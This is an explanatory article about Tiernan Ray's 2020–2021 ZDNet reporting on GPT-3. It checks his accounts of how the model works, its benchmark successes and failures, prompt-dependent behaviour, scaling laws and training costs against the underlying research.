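# Tiernan Ray's ZDNet reporting on GPT-3, 2020–2021

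## Ray's articles and the system they describe

Tiernan Ray is an American journalist who covers artificial intelligence for the technology news site ZDNet. In June and August 2020 he wrote two articles about GPT-3, a program from the San Francisco company OpenAI that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. GPT-3 was by far the largest program of its kind at the time, and OpenAI built ChatGPT, released in November 2022, on a program derived from it. Ray described what GPT-3 could do and where it failed, asked whether making such programs bigger would keep improving them, and reported OpenAI's reasons for keeping GPT-3 on its own computers.

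### The reporter and the articles

Ray came to the subject from business journalism. According to *About Tiernan Ray*, a page on his own website, he has covered technology and business since 1994 and spent more than a decade as technology blogger and columnist at Barron's, an American financial weekly. He also reported for Bloomberg and SmartMoney. By 2019 he was writing a good deal about AI. Fortune's index page *Tiernan Ray* lists pieces from that year on hiring software, automated sales and Cerebras, a start-up that makes unusually large computer chips for AI. He writes about AI weekly at ZDNet, and Prowly's *Tiernan Ray*, an entry in a database of journalists for public relations staff, lists him as a reporter and contributing writer there.

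His writing about GPT-3 reflects that background. He wrote the August article for businesses and devoted several paragraphs to the price of computing, the share price of the chip maker Nvidia, and Nvidia's start-up competitors, including Cerebras. He also asked OpenAI questions, which it answered through a spokesperson, so the article is a first-hand source for some of the company's statements as well as a summary of its research.

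Ray's two articles opened a run of ZDNet pieces on GPT-3 and the models that came after it:

- 1 June 2020, *OpenAI's gigantic GPT-3 hints at the limits of language models for AI*: a news analysis of the GPT-3 research paper, four days after OpenAI posted the paper.
- August 2020, *What is GPT-3?* (2020): a long explainer on how the program works, its history, its uses and its shortcomings.
- April 2021, ZDNet's *Ethics of AI*: a guide to ethical disputes in the field, with GPT-3 as an example of ever larger models and of machine-written text that can repeat and amplify bias.
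- August 2021, *Watch out, GPT-3, here comes AI21's 'Jurassic' language model*: on a competitor from the company AI21 Labs.
- October 2021, *Nvidia clarifies Megatron-Turing scale claim*: on the size of a language model from Nvidia and Microsoft.

### How the program works

GPT-3 is a language model, which means a program that puts a number on how likely each possible next piece of text is. Ray explained the idea in *What is GPT-3?* with a sentence about someone who wants to make an omelet, goes to the fridge and takes out some (blank). Any word at all could fill the blank, even a nonsense word. In most ordinary writing, though, "eggs" is a far better bet than "elephants". Statisticians write this as

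P(eggs | the text so far) > P(elephants | the text so far)

where the vertical bar means "given". Ray used the technical term for such a quantity, conditional probability.

Two details make the picture more exact. GPT-3 looks only at the text before the blank, whereas some other language models, such as Google's BERT, fill a gap by using the words on both sides of it. And its units are tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. The probability that the model gives to a whole passage is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

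P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

GPT-3 writes by scoring every token in its vocabulary, picking one of the likelier ones, adding it to the end of the text and repeating the process with the longer text. After "eggs", for example, a full stop or "and" might score highly. Users can adjust a setting called the temperature, which Ray described as a knob that makes GPT-3 pick less likely combinations of words and so produce more unusual text.

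GPT-3 only continues text, but it can answer questions because the most likely continuation of a question in quiz format is an answer in the same format. The text that a user gives the model to continue is called the prompt. In Ray's first example, the prompt was a question about who played Tess in the television series *Touched by an Angel*. GPT-3 continued with the birth name of the actress Della Reese, her dates of birth and death, and her stage name, much as an encyclopedia entry would begin. In another example, the user supplied poems by C. P. Cavafy and John Ashbery, then only a title and the name of Wallace Stevens, and GPT-3 wrote a new poem to go under them. OpenAI's researchers called this ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt "few-shot learning".

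The probabilities come from a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and multiplies these vectors by successive tables of parameters to produce a score for every possible next token. Before training, the parameters are more or less random. During training, the network predicts the token that follows a stretch of text, and the training software compares that prediction with the actual next token. The software then adjusts all the parameters slightly so that the right token would have scored a little higher. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. Researchers call this prediction task the pretraining objective.

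Ray's definitions became more accurate over the summer. In the June article he called a parameter "a calculation in a neural network" that gives some aspect of the data more or less prominence. This conveys what parameters are for, but a parameter is a number used in the calculation. In August he correctly described the weights as arrays of rows and columns by which the network multiplies each vector.

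His account of training is less accurate. Ray wrote in *What is GPT-3?* that the network compresses text into vectors and then tries to unpack it into a valid sentence, and that it learns its probabilities this way. Some earlier systems did work like that, but GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token and never had to rebuild a sentence it had already seen in full. The difference matters for a newcomer because practice at reconstruction alone wouldn't obviously make a program good at continuing a prompt. The omelet sentence gives a better intuition and is enough to convey the main idea.

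### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

Ray traced GPT-3 back to two advances of 2015. One was attention, developed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They noticed that translation programs compressed every sentence, whatever its length, into a single vector of fixed length, so they let the network search across many vectors and use the ones that mattered for each word. In 2017, Google researchers made attention the core of a new network design, the Transformer, which all the GPT models use.

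The other advance reduced the need for labeled data. Until then most developers had trained language programs on labeled examples, such as English sentences that people had paired with French translations, which are slow and expensive to put together. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le of Google found that a network first trained on unlabeled text needed far fewer labeled examples afterwards. OpenAI combined both advances in 2018 in the first GPT, which stands for "generative pre-trained transformer." "Generative" means that it produces text, and "pre-trained" means that its general training comes before any particular task.

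What changed after that was mostly size. The figures for training text below are the ones Ray gave in August 2020.

| Model | First announced | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | a little over 100 million | about 7,000 books, 5 GB |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion (largest version) | 8 million web pages, 40 GB |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | filtered web pages, 570 GB, plus books and other collections |

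Ray's articles contain some factual errors. He put the 7,000 books at "nearly a million words", but the collection holds nearly a billion; a million would be only about 140 words a book. In June he wrote that GPT-2, like GPT-3, had learned from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. In August he correctly reported that OpenAI had assembled GPT-2's training text itself, from pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to.

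He also told readers in June that GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred times as much text as GPT-2. He was following OpenAI's researchers, who had written that both the model and its dataset had grown by roughly that factor. The parameter count did grow that much, from 1.5 billion to 175 billion, or about 117 times, but the text grew less. Ray's own August figures imply a factor of about 14. *GPT-3*, a 2020 survey by the language technologist Robert Dale, gives roughly 10 billion tokens for GPT-2 and 499 billion for GPT-3, a factor of about 50.

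GPT-3's release dates are easy to confuse because OpenAI released it in stages. It posted the research paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, on 28 May 2020. On 11 June it announced an API, which lets customers send prompts to a model that stays on OpenAI's machines, and opened access to approved applicants from a waitlist. Outsiders' experiments did not fill social media until mid-July, when enough people had access. Dale dates the announcement to June, which fits the API better than the paper.

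### The coverage in 2020

When Ray's first article appeared, hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have tried GPT-3. He worked from the paper and built his story around a passage near its end in which the researchers conceded that their general approach might run into limits. Most other reporters came to GPT-3 seven weeks later, through the demonstrations.

Early demonstrations of GPT-3 were striking. On 13 July 2020 Sharif Shameem, head of the start-up Debuild, posted a tool in which a user described a web page layout in plain English and GPT-3 wrote the code for it. Four days later he had made a small working app the same way. The artist Mario Klingemann gave GPT-3 a title, the name of the Victorian humorist Jerome K. Jerome and the single word "It", and got back a story about Twitter in Jerome's style. The developer Arram Sabeti wrote that playing with GPT-3 felt "like seeing the future".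 MIT Technology Review collected several of these reactions on 20 July in *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, which attributed the program's versatility to excellent engineering and denied that it showed real intelligence.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already tweeted on 19 July that "The GPT-3 hype is way too much." He called the program impressive but said it had "serious weaknesses", sometimes made "very silly mistakes" and was only an early glimpse of what AI would become. The tweet became a standard quotation. MIT Technology Review quoted it the next day, and in August Ray used it to open the section of his explainer on criticism from outside OpenAI. Dale also welcomed the tweet, but he objected that saying a program makes mistakes assumes it intended something, and GPT-3 has no intentions.

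Dale's December 2020 survey allows a rough comparison of Ray's reporting with other coverage. It opens with eight headlines, four from the technology press and four from general news outlets. Ray's is the first listed and the earliest, and the next three all date from the second half of July. MIT Technology Review used "shockingly good" and "completely mindless" in the same line, and The Verge called the technology "astonishingly powerful but still fighting its flaws". Wired asked whether a person or a machine had written its headline, then promised to show how far the field had come and how far it had to go. Dale found that all four presented the technology as impressive but limited.

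The general press sounded more nervous. On 24 July, the BBC asked, "Have we seen our future?" The New York Times said machines were getting "terrifyingly good" at writing, The Economist called GPT-3 "eerily human-like", and The Telegraph said people should worry more about machine-written text than about deepfakes. Dale called these headlines "a little more alarmist", but added that the articles themselves were mostly calmer and reported the program's limitations fairly well.

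Dale was much harder on The Guardian, which claimed that a robot had written all of an essay it published. But the paper's editors had asked GPT-3 for eight essays and combined the best parts. They said this was no different from editing a person's work, a claim Dale thought was close to an insult to the paper's human writers.

Unlike the other seven headlines, Ray's contains no praise, except perhaps the word "gigantic", and it presents GPT-3's limits as the news. Timing must be part of the reason, since a reporter with only a research paper to go on has no poems or working apps to be amazed by. Ray's first place in Dale's list doesn't prove that he was the first journalist to cover GPT-3. Dale offered the headlines as a sample, and in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, a sceptical essay of the same summer, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis counted hundreds of outlets that had written about the program since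 May. The list does show that a readily available article had raised the question of GPT-3's limits for a general technology audience well before the excitement started.

ZDNet's doubts about such programs may go back further. In the August explainer, Ray linked to a piece called *No, this AI can't finish your sentence*. The link gives neither an author nor a date, so Ray may or may not have written it. The title looks like a retort to *Finally, A Machine That Can Finish Your Sentence*, Cade Metz's 2018 New York Times article about BERT. In August 2018, researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence published a test in which a program must choose the most plausible continuation of a short description. People scored 88 percent, and the best programs of the day scored less than 60. Within months BERT had passed 86, and a reader of the Times headline could easily have concluded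 that the problem was solved.

Ray's own view is fairly clear from the June article. He noted the high scores of GPT-2 and BERT and wrote that the models were "ace'ing tests," but he reminded readers that many people had found no meaningful understanding of language in any of these models.

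## What GPT-3 could and could not do

GPT-3 achieved the scores that Ray mentioned in June with only a prompt, whereas most language programs of the time received extra training for each test.

### Few-shot learning and fine-tuning

To test few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used words that do not exist. One of their prompts works like this:

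1. The researchers define a "whatpu" as a small, furry animal native to Tanzania. They write a line announcing an example sentence, then supply the sentence themselves, about some very cute whatpus on a trip to Africa.
2. They define a second invented word: to do a "farduddle" is to jump up and down really fast. They repeat the announcing line with the new word in it and stop there.
3. GPT-3 processes the whole text and scores every possible next token. Given the pattern so far, the likeliest continuation is a sentence with "farduddle" in it.
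4. GPT-3 writes that sentence one token at a time. In this case it described a girl who gets excited during a game of tag and starts doing "these crazy farduddles".

Steps 1 to 4 do not change GPT-3's parameters. The definitions affect the output only because they are part of the text, so a user who starts a new prompt has to supply them again.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, is a further round of training. Developers collect thousands or even hundreds of thousands of labeled examples of one task, and the training software adjusts the network's parameters to fit them. If θ stands for the original parameters and θ′ for the adjusted ones, the two methods use different probabilities to pick an answer:

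Few-shot: P(answer | examples, question; θ)

Fine-tuned: P(answer | question; θ′)

A fine-tuned model usually scores higher on its task. But it needs a large new dataset for each task, and it may learn accidental patterns in the data that help only on the test. A few-shot prompt needs only 10 to 100 examples, about as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 can process at once. Brown and colleagues also tested GPT-3 with a single example ("one-shot") and with just an instruction ("zero-shot"). They did not fine-tune it.

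In June, Ray correctly wrote in *OpenAI's gigantic GPT-3 hints at the limits of language models for AI* that the network is "not re-trained" for a new task. In August, *What is GPT-3?* wrongly described the handful of examples in the prompt as "what's called a fine-tuning step", but few-shot learning involves no fine-tuning. The mistake also contradicts a later complaint in the same article that a business cannot tune GPT-3 with its own data. If examples in a prompt counted as fine-tuning, any customer with access could have tuned the model this way.

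The paper also contradicts Ray's August description of training as compressing and unpacking sentences. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token and did not use objectives such as denoising, in which a network learns to restore damaged text.

### What it could do

Ray's examples of GPT-3's abilities came partly from OpenAI's paper and partly from users with early access. The researchers explained how they had chosen their samples, but the users did not do so in the posts Ray reproduced.

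GPT-3 wrote the poem in the style of Wallace Stevens. Brown and colleagues tried a few prompts, chose one, and used it to generate four poems without picking among them. They edited the poems only by cutting each one off where GPT-3 began a new title or drifted into prose. Ray printed the first of the four. The prompt contained no poem by Stevens, so any resemblance to his work had to come from what GPT-3 had learned in training.

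*What is GPT-3?* presents the answer key to a question about Manhattan rents as GPT-3's own answer. Ray wrote that GPT-3 received a short passage about falling rents and the statement "Manhattan comes cheap", and answered "false". He offered this as an example of GPT-3 taking a test of reasoning. The passage, the question and the answer all appear in an appendix where Brown and colleagues show how they formatted their test questions. They note at the top of the appendix that it contains no samples from GPT-3.

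The same goes for the Della Reese answer near the top of Ray's explainer. His version reproduces a typo from the appendix, a curly bracket in place of the dash between her dates. GPT-3 may well have got the Manhattan question right, since it answered 75.6 percent of that benchmark correctly after seeing 32 examples. It is less likely to have got the Della Reese question right, because it correctly answered only 29.9 percent of the benchmark that question comes from.

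Sharif Shameem's generator, which turned plain-English descriptions into code, was a real but selected example of GPT-3's use. Shameem did not say in his tweets how many attempts he made or which kinds of request failed. Ray also described Sapling's software, which suggested replies to customer service staff, and Latitude's text adventure game, AI Dungeon, which used GPT-3 to write the story as the player typed. He gave no figures for how often the results were usable. These examples show that GPT-3 could do such things at least sometimes, which was news, but a business deciding whether to rely on it would need to know how often it succeeded.

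The benchmarks in the paper do provide rates. The table gives some of the few-shot results that Brown and colleagues reported.

| Task | GPT-3, few-shot | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 86.4% | 68.0%, best earlier result |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 71.2% | 68.0%, fine-tuned system that could look things up |
| Word analogies from the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 65.2% | 57%, average applicant |
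| Adding two-digit numbers | 100% | |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 80.2% | |
| A mixed set of language tasks (SuperGLUE) | 71.8 points | 89.0, best fine-tuned model |
| High school reading comprehension (RACE-h) | 46.8% | 90.0%, best fine-tuned model |
| Deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | 49.4% | 50%, guessing |
| Spelling a reversed word the right way round | 0.4% | |

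Ray's June statement that GPT-3 sometimes beat models fine-tuned for a single task is accurate. GPT-3 did well at recalling facts and completing passages, but it often did badly when it had to compare two pieces of text.

### Where it failed

In June, Ray singled out GPT-3's failure at natural language inference, or NLI, in which a program reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the statement follows from the passage, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers from Facebook and the University of North Carolina built a harder version, Adversarial NLI, by having people write questions meant to be difficult for programs. In one example, the passage describes Fulton MacGregor, a Scottish politician who serves as liaison officer to a cabinet secretary, and the statement is that he swears she is his best friend. The correct answer is "neither", because the passage doesn't mention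 friendship.

Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33 percent. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored 36.8, 34.0 and 40.2 percent on the test's three rounds. Each round had 1,000 questions or slightly more, so luck alone would typically move a guesser's score by about 1.5 points. The second score is therefore no better than guessing, but the third is clearly better. Ray quoted the researchers' summary, "little better than chance", which is fair overall. He left out that they saw "signs of life" in the third round, where all their smaller models had stayed at chance.

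He also wrote, correctly, that the researchers were not exactly sure why GPT-3 fell short. They suggested that comparing two texts may be easier for a network that can use the words on both sides of each word. GPT-3 reads in one direction, so it processes the passage before it reaches the statement.

In August Ray cited the question "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?" as an example of GPT-3's poor performance on individual tests. Brown and colleagues wrote that they had noticed this weakness "informally", and they gave no score for it. On PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, GPT-3 scored 82.8 percent, above the previous best of 79.4. They marked that result with an asterisk because some of the web pages behind the questions were in GPT-3's training text. The cheese question shows that GPT-3 could score well on a benchmark and still make elementary mistakes, but it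 does not show how common those mistakes were.

Ray's point about long passages has better support. He quoted the researchers' admission that GPT-3's writing starts to "lose coherence over sufficiently long passages", and added from his own reading that it becomes tedious and contradicts itself. The problem was hard to spot in short texts. In one experiment, about 80 Americans judged whether news articles of roughly 200 words came from a person or from GPT-3, and they were right 52 percent of the time (guessing would give 50). A separate group, shown articles from a deliberately bad program instead of GPT-3's, was right 86 percent of the time. In a second experiment, with articles of about 500 words, readers were again right 52 percent of the time. So the loss of coherence either began beyond 500 words or was too subtle for most readers to notice.

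The failed joke is much weaker evidence, because GPT-3 can produce a different punchline on the next try. When prompted with the question of what one plate said to the other, GPT-3 produced "Dip me!" instead of "Dinner is on me!" Ray credited such examples to unnamed programmers.

### Nonsense questions and better prompts

Ray's most memorable example was a question about how many eyes a foot has. It comes from *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, which the software engineer Kevin Lacker published on 6 July 2020. Ray quoted GPT-3's answer as "My foot has two eyes", but the answer in Lacker's test was "Your foot has two eyes". GPT-3 also said that the sun has one eye and explained how to "sporgle a morgle", a nonsense phrase.

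Lacker had started each session with OpenAI's standard prompt for question answering, which has five sensible questions with correct answers. GPT-3 then answered many ordinary questions correctly, such as how many eyes a giraffe has and what is in the northwest corner of Ohio (Toledo). But it also answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster and that William Penn was president of the United States in 1700. It had trouble keeping track of several steps as well. When asked to reverse a list of eight numbers, it got the order wrong, although it could write a correct line of code to reverse the list.

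Nothing in that prompt suggested that GPT-3 could reject a question. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI responded by adding an introduction about a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and two examples of nonsense questions. GPT-3 then rejected such questions. Lacker linked to this reply in the original post and warned that GPT-3's behavior could change drastically with the prompt.

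*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* reports a larger test of Cammarata's idea. With more examples in the prompt, GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions, including the one about eyes on a foot. It missed only a question about the volume of a square, which people get wrong too. But it rejected 7 of 36 sensible questions. Five of those were questions it could not have answered, such as what Cleopatra ate for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar. One of the other two was a request for the address of San Francisco City Hall.

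Even these figures slightly overstate GPT-3's performance, because the tester improved the prompt during the test. GPT-3 at first dismissed a question about how a hard drive works, apparently because both "how" questions in the prompt were nonsense. It answered correctly after the tester added two sensible ones, and the final count includes this as a success.

Other users got similar results. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, asked GPT-3 to sort questions into ones it could answer, ones it could not, and nonsense. On a very small sample, it did better than chance but was not reliable. In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, GPT-3 rejected a question about an undersea tunnel that does not exist, but it also rejected a reasonable question about the size of a writer's childhood home.

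These replies undermine the foot example as proof that GPT-3 couldn't tell sense from nonsense. Its success with one prompt shows that it has the ability in some form, so its failure with another may only mean that the prompt was poor. The original failure still matters to a company putting GPT-3 in front of customers, though, because customers ask things that nobody planned for, and the improved prompt made GPT-3 refuse some good questions as well as nonsense.

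Directly after the foot example in *What is GPT-3?*, Ray wrote that good output depends partly on the effort put into writing effective prompts, and said that this might become a new kind of programming. He did not mention that users had already found a prompt that dealt with the foot question.

Ray also reported that Max Woolf, an experienced user of several GPT versions, considered GPT-3 better than its predecessors only on average. Some of its output was remarkable and some was not good at all, and Woolf compared it to Siri, Apple's unreliable voice assistant. Better prompts only partly address this, because at most settings GPT-3 picks tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce both good and bad answers.

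### Is GPT-3 really learning?

Ray used this question as a heading in the August explainer and began with a narrow yes, because training adjusts the program's parameters automatically and it can then do things that nobody explicitly programmed. Whether it thinks is a separate question. He asked readers to imagine holding in their heads a score for how likely words are to appear together. He suggested that they would probably call the sentences they produced that way "merely statistical" and feel that something was missing.

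Ray then compared GPT-3 to Clever Hans, a German horse whose owner exhibited him as able to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Hans was actually responding to his owner's body language and could not perform without it. Ray argued that GPT-3 similarly answers the Manhattan question by reproducing patterns in texts and in the format of questions, without knowing anything about New York or real estate.

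The comparison has another weakness, besides the fact that the Manhattan answer was not GPT-3's. People discovered that Hans relied on cues by removing them and watching his performance collapse. Ray did not describe any such test of GPT-3, but the paper contains some that come close.

GPT-3 could do some arithmetic, apparently without having memorized the answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17, yet GPT-3 solved about 80 percent of the 2,000. Its wrong answers often came from mistakes such as forgetting to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. But its accuracy fell to about 25 percent with four-digit numbers and below 10 percent with five-digit numbers, so it had not learned a method that works for numbers of any length.

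Another task asked GPT-3 to restore words that had punctuation marks or spaces inserted between their letters. It got 8 percent right with only an instruction, 45 percent with one example and 67 percent with many. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-3 can learn some tasks from the prompt itself. They thought it must be drawing on skills from training for others, such as translation, but they could not say exactly which tasks belong in which group.

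Adversarial NLI, however, a test designed to defeat the shortcuts that programs use, supports the analogy with Hans. GPT-3's scores on it dropped close to chance, much as Hans's did. The analogy therefore fits only some of GPT-3's results.

Ray did not dismiss GPT-3 as merely statistical. He noted that people keep changing their minds about what counts as artificial intelligence, a point he credited to the historian Pamela McCorduck. He wrote that a program that calculates probabilities across huge amounts of text might have "an alien intelligence other than our own", and that dismissing it "seems premature" because GPT-3's abilities emerge from many simple operations working together. This is a good reply to the "merely statistical" objection, since a probability score can result from very complicated processing. But many complex systems have emergent properties without being intelligent,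 and Ray did not say what evidence would settle the question.

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis were less generous, calling GPT-3 a "bloviator", someone who talks at length and says little, in an August 2020 essay. They published the tests behind the essay separately in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. Most of the tests asked GPT-3 to continue a short story about an everyday mishap. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, someone needs to get a dining table through a narrow doorway, and GPT-3 had them cut the door in half with a table saw.

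OpenAI had refused Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests for them. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 tests. These totals don't measure how often GPT-3 fails in general, because the two had designed the stories to be difficult, tried them first on AI Dungeon, and thrown out any that the game handled well. The set also contains near-duplicates and prompts with typing errors. Marcus and Davis disclosed all this, called the totals "essentially meaningless" and warned other researchers not to use the collection as a benchmark.

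Marcus and Davis's prompts also contained no worked examples, so the tests left out the few-shot setting in which GPT-3 usually did best. GPT-3 had to continue a story, and a likely continuation need not be a sensible one. In the grape juice story, the drink "looks OK" and the drinker can't smell anything, which is how a story about poisoning might begin. Some of the grading was also strict. Marcus and Davis failed a continuation in which a diner without a spoon asked to share a neighbor's, on the grounds that nobody does this in a restaurant.

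Their results also support Woolf's point about uneven quality. They ran most prompts at two settings, one of which always picks the likeliest token. When the drink contained bleach, the drinker ended up in the hospital at that setting, but at the more random one took a big gulp and found that it "tastes OK".

Many of the failures, including the sawn door, are still hard to explain away. They show that GPT-3 could fail to make sense of quite ordinary situations. But without a meaningful failure rate, they don't show whether it had no understanding of the world or a patchy one. Ray's reluctance to dismiss GPT-3 fits that evidence better than the essay's title does, though he based it on a general argument about intelligence, not on test results.

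## Whether bigger models would keep improving

In his first article, Ray leaned towards the view that a larger program would repeat such failures more fluently rather than fix them, though the research paper he was reading contained evidence for both possibilities.

### The warning in the paper

The main evidence in *OpenAI's gigantic GPT-3 hints at the limits of language models for AI* is a sentence by OpenAI's researchers. They wrote that scaling up any language model "may eventually run into (or could already be running into) the limits" of its pretraining objective, which for GPT-3 is predicting the next token. Ray took this to mean that a more powerful network with more text "may not yield better results", and called the conclusion "momentous".

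Ray was even more startled by a second remark. The researchers wrote that useful language systems, such as virtual assistants, might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions than as making predictions. An assistant that books flights has to get the right ticket, not just continue the text in a likely way. Ray inferred that prediction itself might be the wrong approach. He still expected models to keep growing, because GPT-3's scores would make people want bigger ones. As a sign of this, he mentioned a talk by the chip company Tenstorrent about networks with over a trillion parameters.

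The sentence comes from the paper's section on limitations, not from its "concluding section", as Ray wrote. It opens a paragraph with three reasons for doubt:

- The objective gives every token equal weight, so a wrong comma can count as much as a wrong dose in a medical text.
- Prediction is an awkward way to specify a task, which is where the remark about goal-directed actions comes in.
- A model trained only on text has no experience of the physical world.

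The researchers went further than the sentence Ray quoted, writing that scaling up prediction alone is "likely to hit limits" and that developers will probably have to add something else. They suggested learning the objective from people, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (training by reward), and adding images.

Ray didn't exaggerate the researchers' doubts about prediction alone, and he left out their firmest statement of those doubts. But he made it sound as if they might abandon prediction, when they wanted to add to it. He also wrote that they had left their answer for another time, but the paper gives their suggestions at the end of the same paragraph. The paper concludes that very large language models may be an important ingredient of general language systems, which is more hopeful than Ray's article.

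### The case for scaling

Ray's June article does not mention the best evidence on the other side, which came from the same people. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and eight colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. All ten are also authors of the GPT-3 paper. They studied a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

L = −(1/n) × [ln P(w₁) + ln P(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

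*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss using the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The model's overall loss is the average over every token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11, so a lower loss means better predictions.

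Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as parameters, text or computing power increase. The GPT-3 paper gives this version for computing power:

L ≈ 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is the computing used in training, in petaflop/s-days, a unit explained below. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The formula predicts a loss of about 1.73 for that amount, and the actual loss was close to that. The curve had held up to 100 times more computing than anyone had tested before, and the loss showed no sign that scaling had stopped working.

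By the same formula, ten times as much computing lowers the loss by only about 10 percent, and halving the loss would take nearly two million times as much.

The essayist Gwern Branwen drew the boldest conclusion from these results in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). He argued that once researchers have a network design that scales well, they can simply train bigger versions on more data, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to lower the loss. A small network learns spelling and then grammar. After that, much of the remaining error comes from harder problems, such as working out whether a character who died in chapter two can speak in chapter five. On this view, GPT-3's mistakes mean it is still too small.

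The disagreement is largely about those remaining errors. If the network can reduce them only by learning facts and learning to reason, then training it to predict text is a very good way to teach it both. But the errors affect few tokens, so fixing them barely lowers the average error, which is why the researchers worried about giving all tokens equal weight.

Even the scaling laws paper predicted that the curves would flatten, because no program can predict language perfectly. Its formulas began to contradict one another at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computing and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. The computing used to train GPT-3 was already within that range.

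Brown and colleagues raised the concern again in a statement for NeurIPS, the research conference that gave their paper an award in December 2020. "We are probably approaching the limits of scaling," they wrote, adding that GPT-3 would need to be combined with new ideas. The statement is unsigned, but the name in its file name is that of Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research. They didn't explain whether "limits" meant smaller gains or a shortage of money and chips. The statement is blunter than the sentence Ray had quoted six months earlier, and it makes his June headline look reasonable.

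### The computing bill

By August, Ray presented both sides. In *What is GPT-3?* he quoted Kenny Daniel, chief technology officer of the software company Algorithmia, who said GPT-3 shows "we have not come close to the limits of scaling-up AI". Near the end, Ray returned to the limits passage and wrote that pretraining "might eventually run out of gas". This time he included the researchers' suggestions, and compared the suggested use of reinforcement learning to its use in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. The article is more balanced than the June one, but it sets an executive's opinion against a research team's caution. It still leaves out the scaling laws, which would have given readers some basis for choosing between the two views.

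Ray's figures for computing power mostly hold up. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, so GPT-3's training took

3,640 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ operations

A rule of thumb gives nearly the same answer. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens is 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

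Ray reported an estimate that training GPT-3 on a single chip would take 355 years and cost $4.6 million. The estimate comes from Li's post for the cloud company Lambda, *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*. Li assumed that one Nvidia V100 chip performs 28 trillion operations a second continuously. At $1.50 an hour, 355 years costs $4.66 million.

The price Ray called "standard" was the lowest rate Li could find, for customers who reserved chips for three years. The speed is a theoretical figure. It assumes that using less precise numbers doubles the chip's ordinary rating, but it is only a quarter of the theoretical maximum for the V100's specialized circuits. The result is a rough estimate of the cost of renting the hardware for one successful training run. It is not an estimate of what OpenAI spent, and it leaves out failed runs, smaller test models and salaries.

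At 4 bytes each, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 700 GB. Ray wrote that this was ten times the memory of a single chip, but it was nearly 15 times the 48 GB of the largest chip Li mentioned. Storing each parameter in 2 bytes would halve the memory needed.

Ray also got the size of the original Transformer wrong. He gave it 110 million parameters, but Google's 2017 paper lists 65 million for the basic version and 213 million for the large one. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million, so he may have confused the Transformer with BERT.

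### Bigger than GPT-3

In August 2021, Ray reported on a slightly larger rival to GPT-3 in *Watch out, GPT-3, here comes AI21's 'Jurassic' language model*. Jurassic had 178 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, but Ray presented size as the least interesting difference between them. AI21 Labs had used 76 layers instead of GPT-3's 96 and made each one wider, with vectors of 13,824 numbers instead of 12,288. Chips can do more of a wide network's work in parallel, and AI21 reported 26 percent faster text generation on the same hardware.

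Arithmetic supports Ray's point. The layers of such a network contain about 12 × layers × width² parameters, or roughly 174 billion for both GPT-3 and Jurassic. Jurassic's extra three billion come from its larger vocabulary, because the network stores a vector for each token and Jurassic has 256,000 tokens to GPT-3's 50,000. Many of Jurassic's tokens are whole phrases, so more examples fit into a prompt. AI21 claimed that this improved few-shot results, but warned that such tests are "notoriously tricky" because scores depend on the choice of prompt.

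In October 2021, Nvidia and Microsoft presented Megatron-Turing, with 530 billion parameters, as the largest model of its kind, although Nvidia's own list included one with a trillion. When ZDNet asked about the discrepancy, Nvidia's Paresh Kharya said the company had never trained the trillion-parameter model to convergence, the point at which a model is ready for use. An untrained network can write nonsense no matter how many parameters it has. Engineers had run the model for a few minutes at a time to measure how fast the hardware worked, a measurement Kharya compared to a car's miles per gallon.

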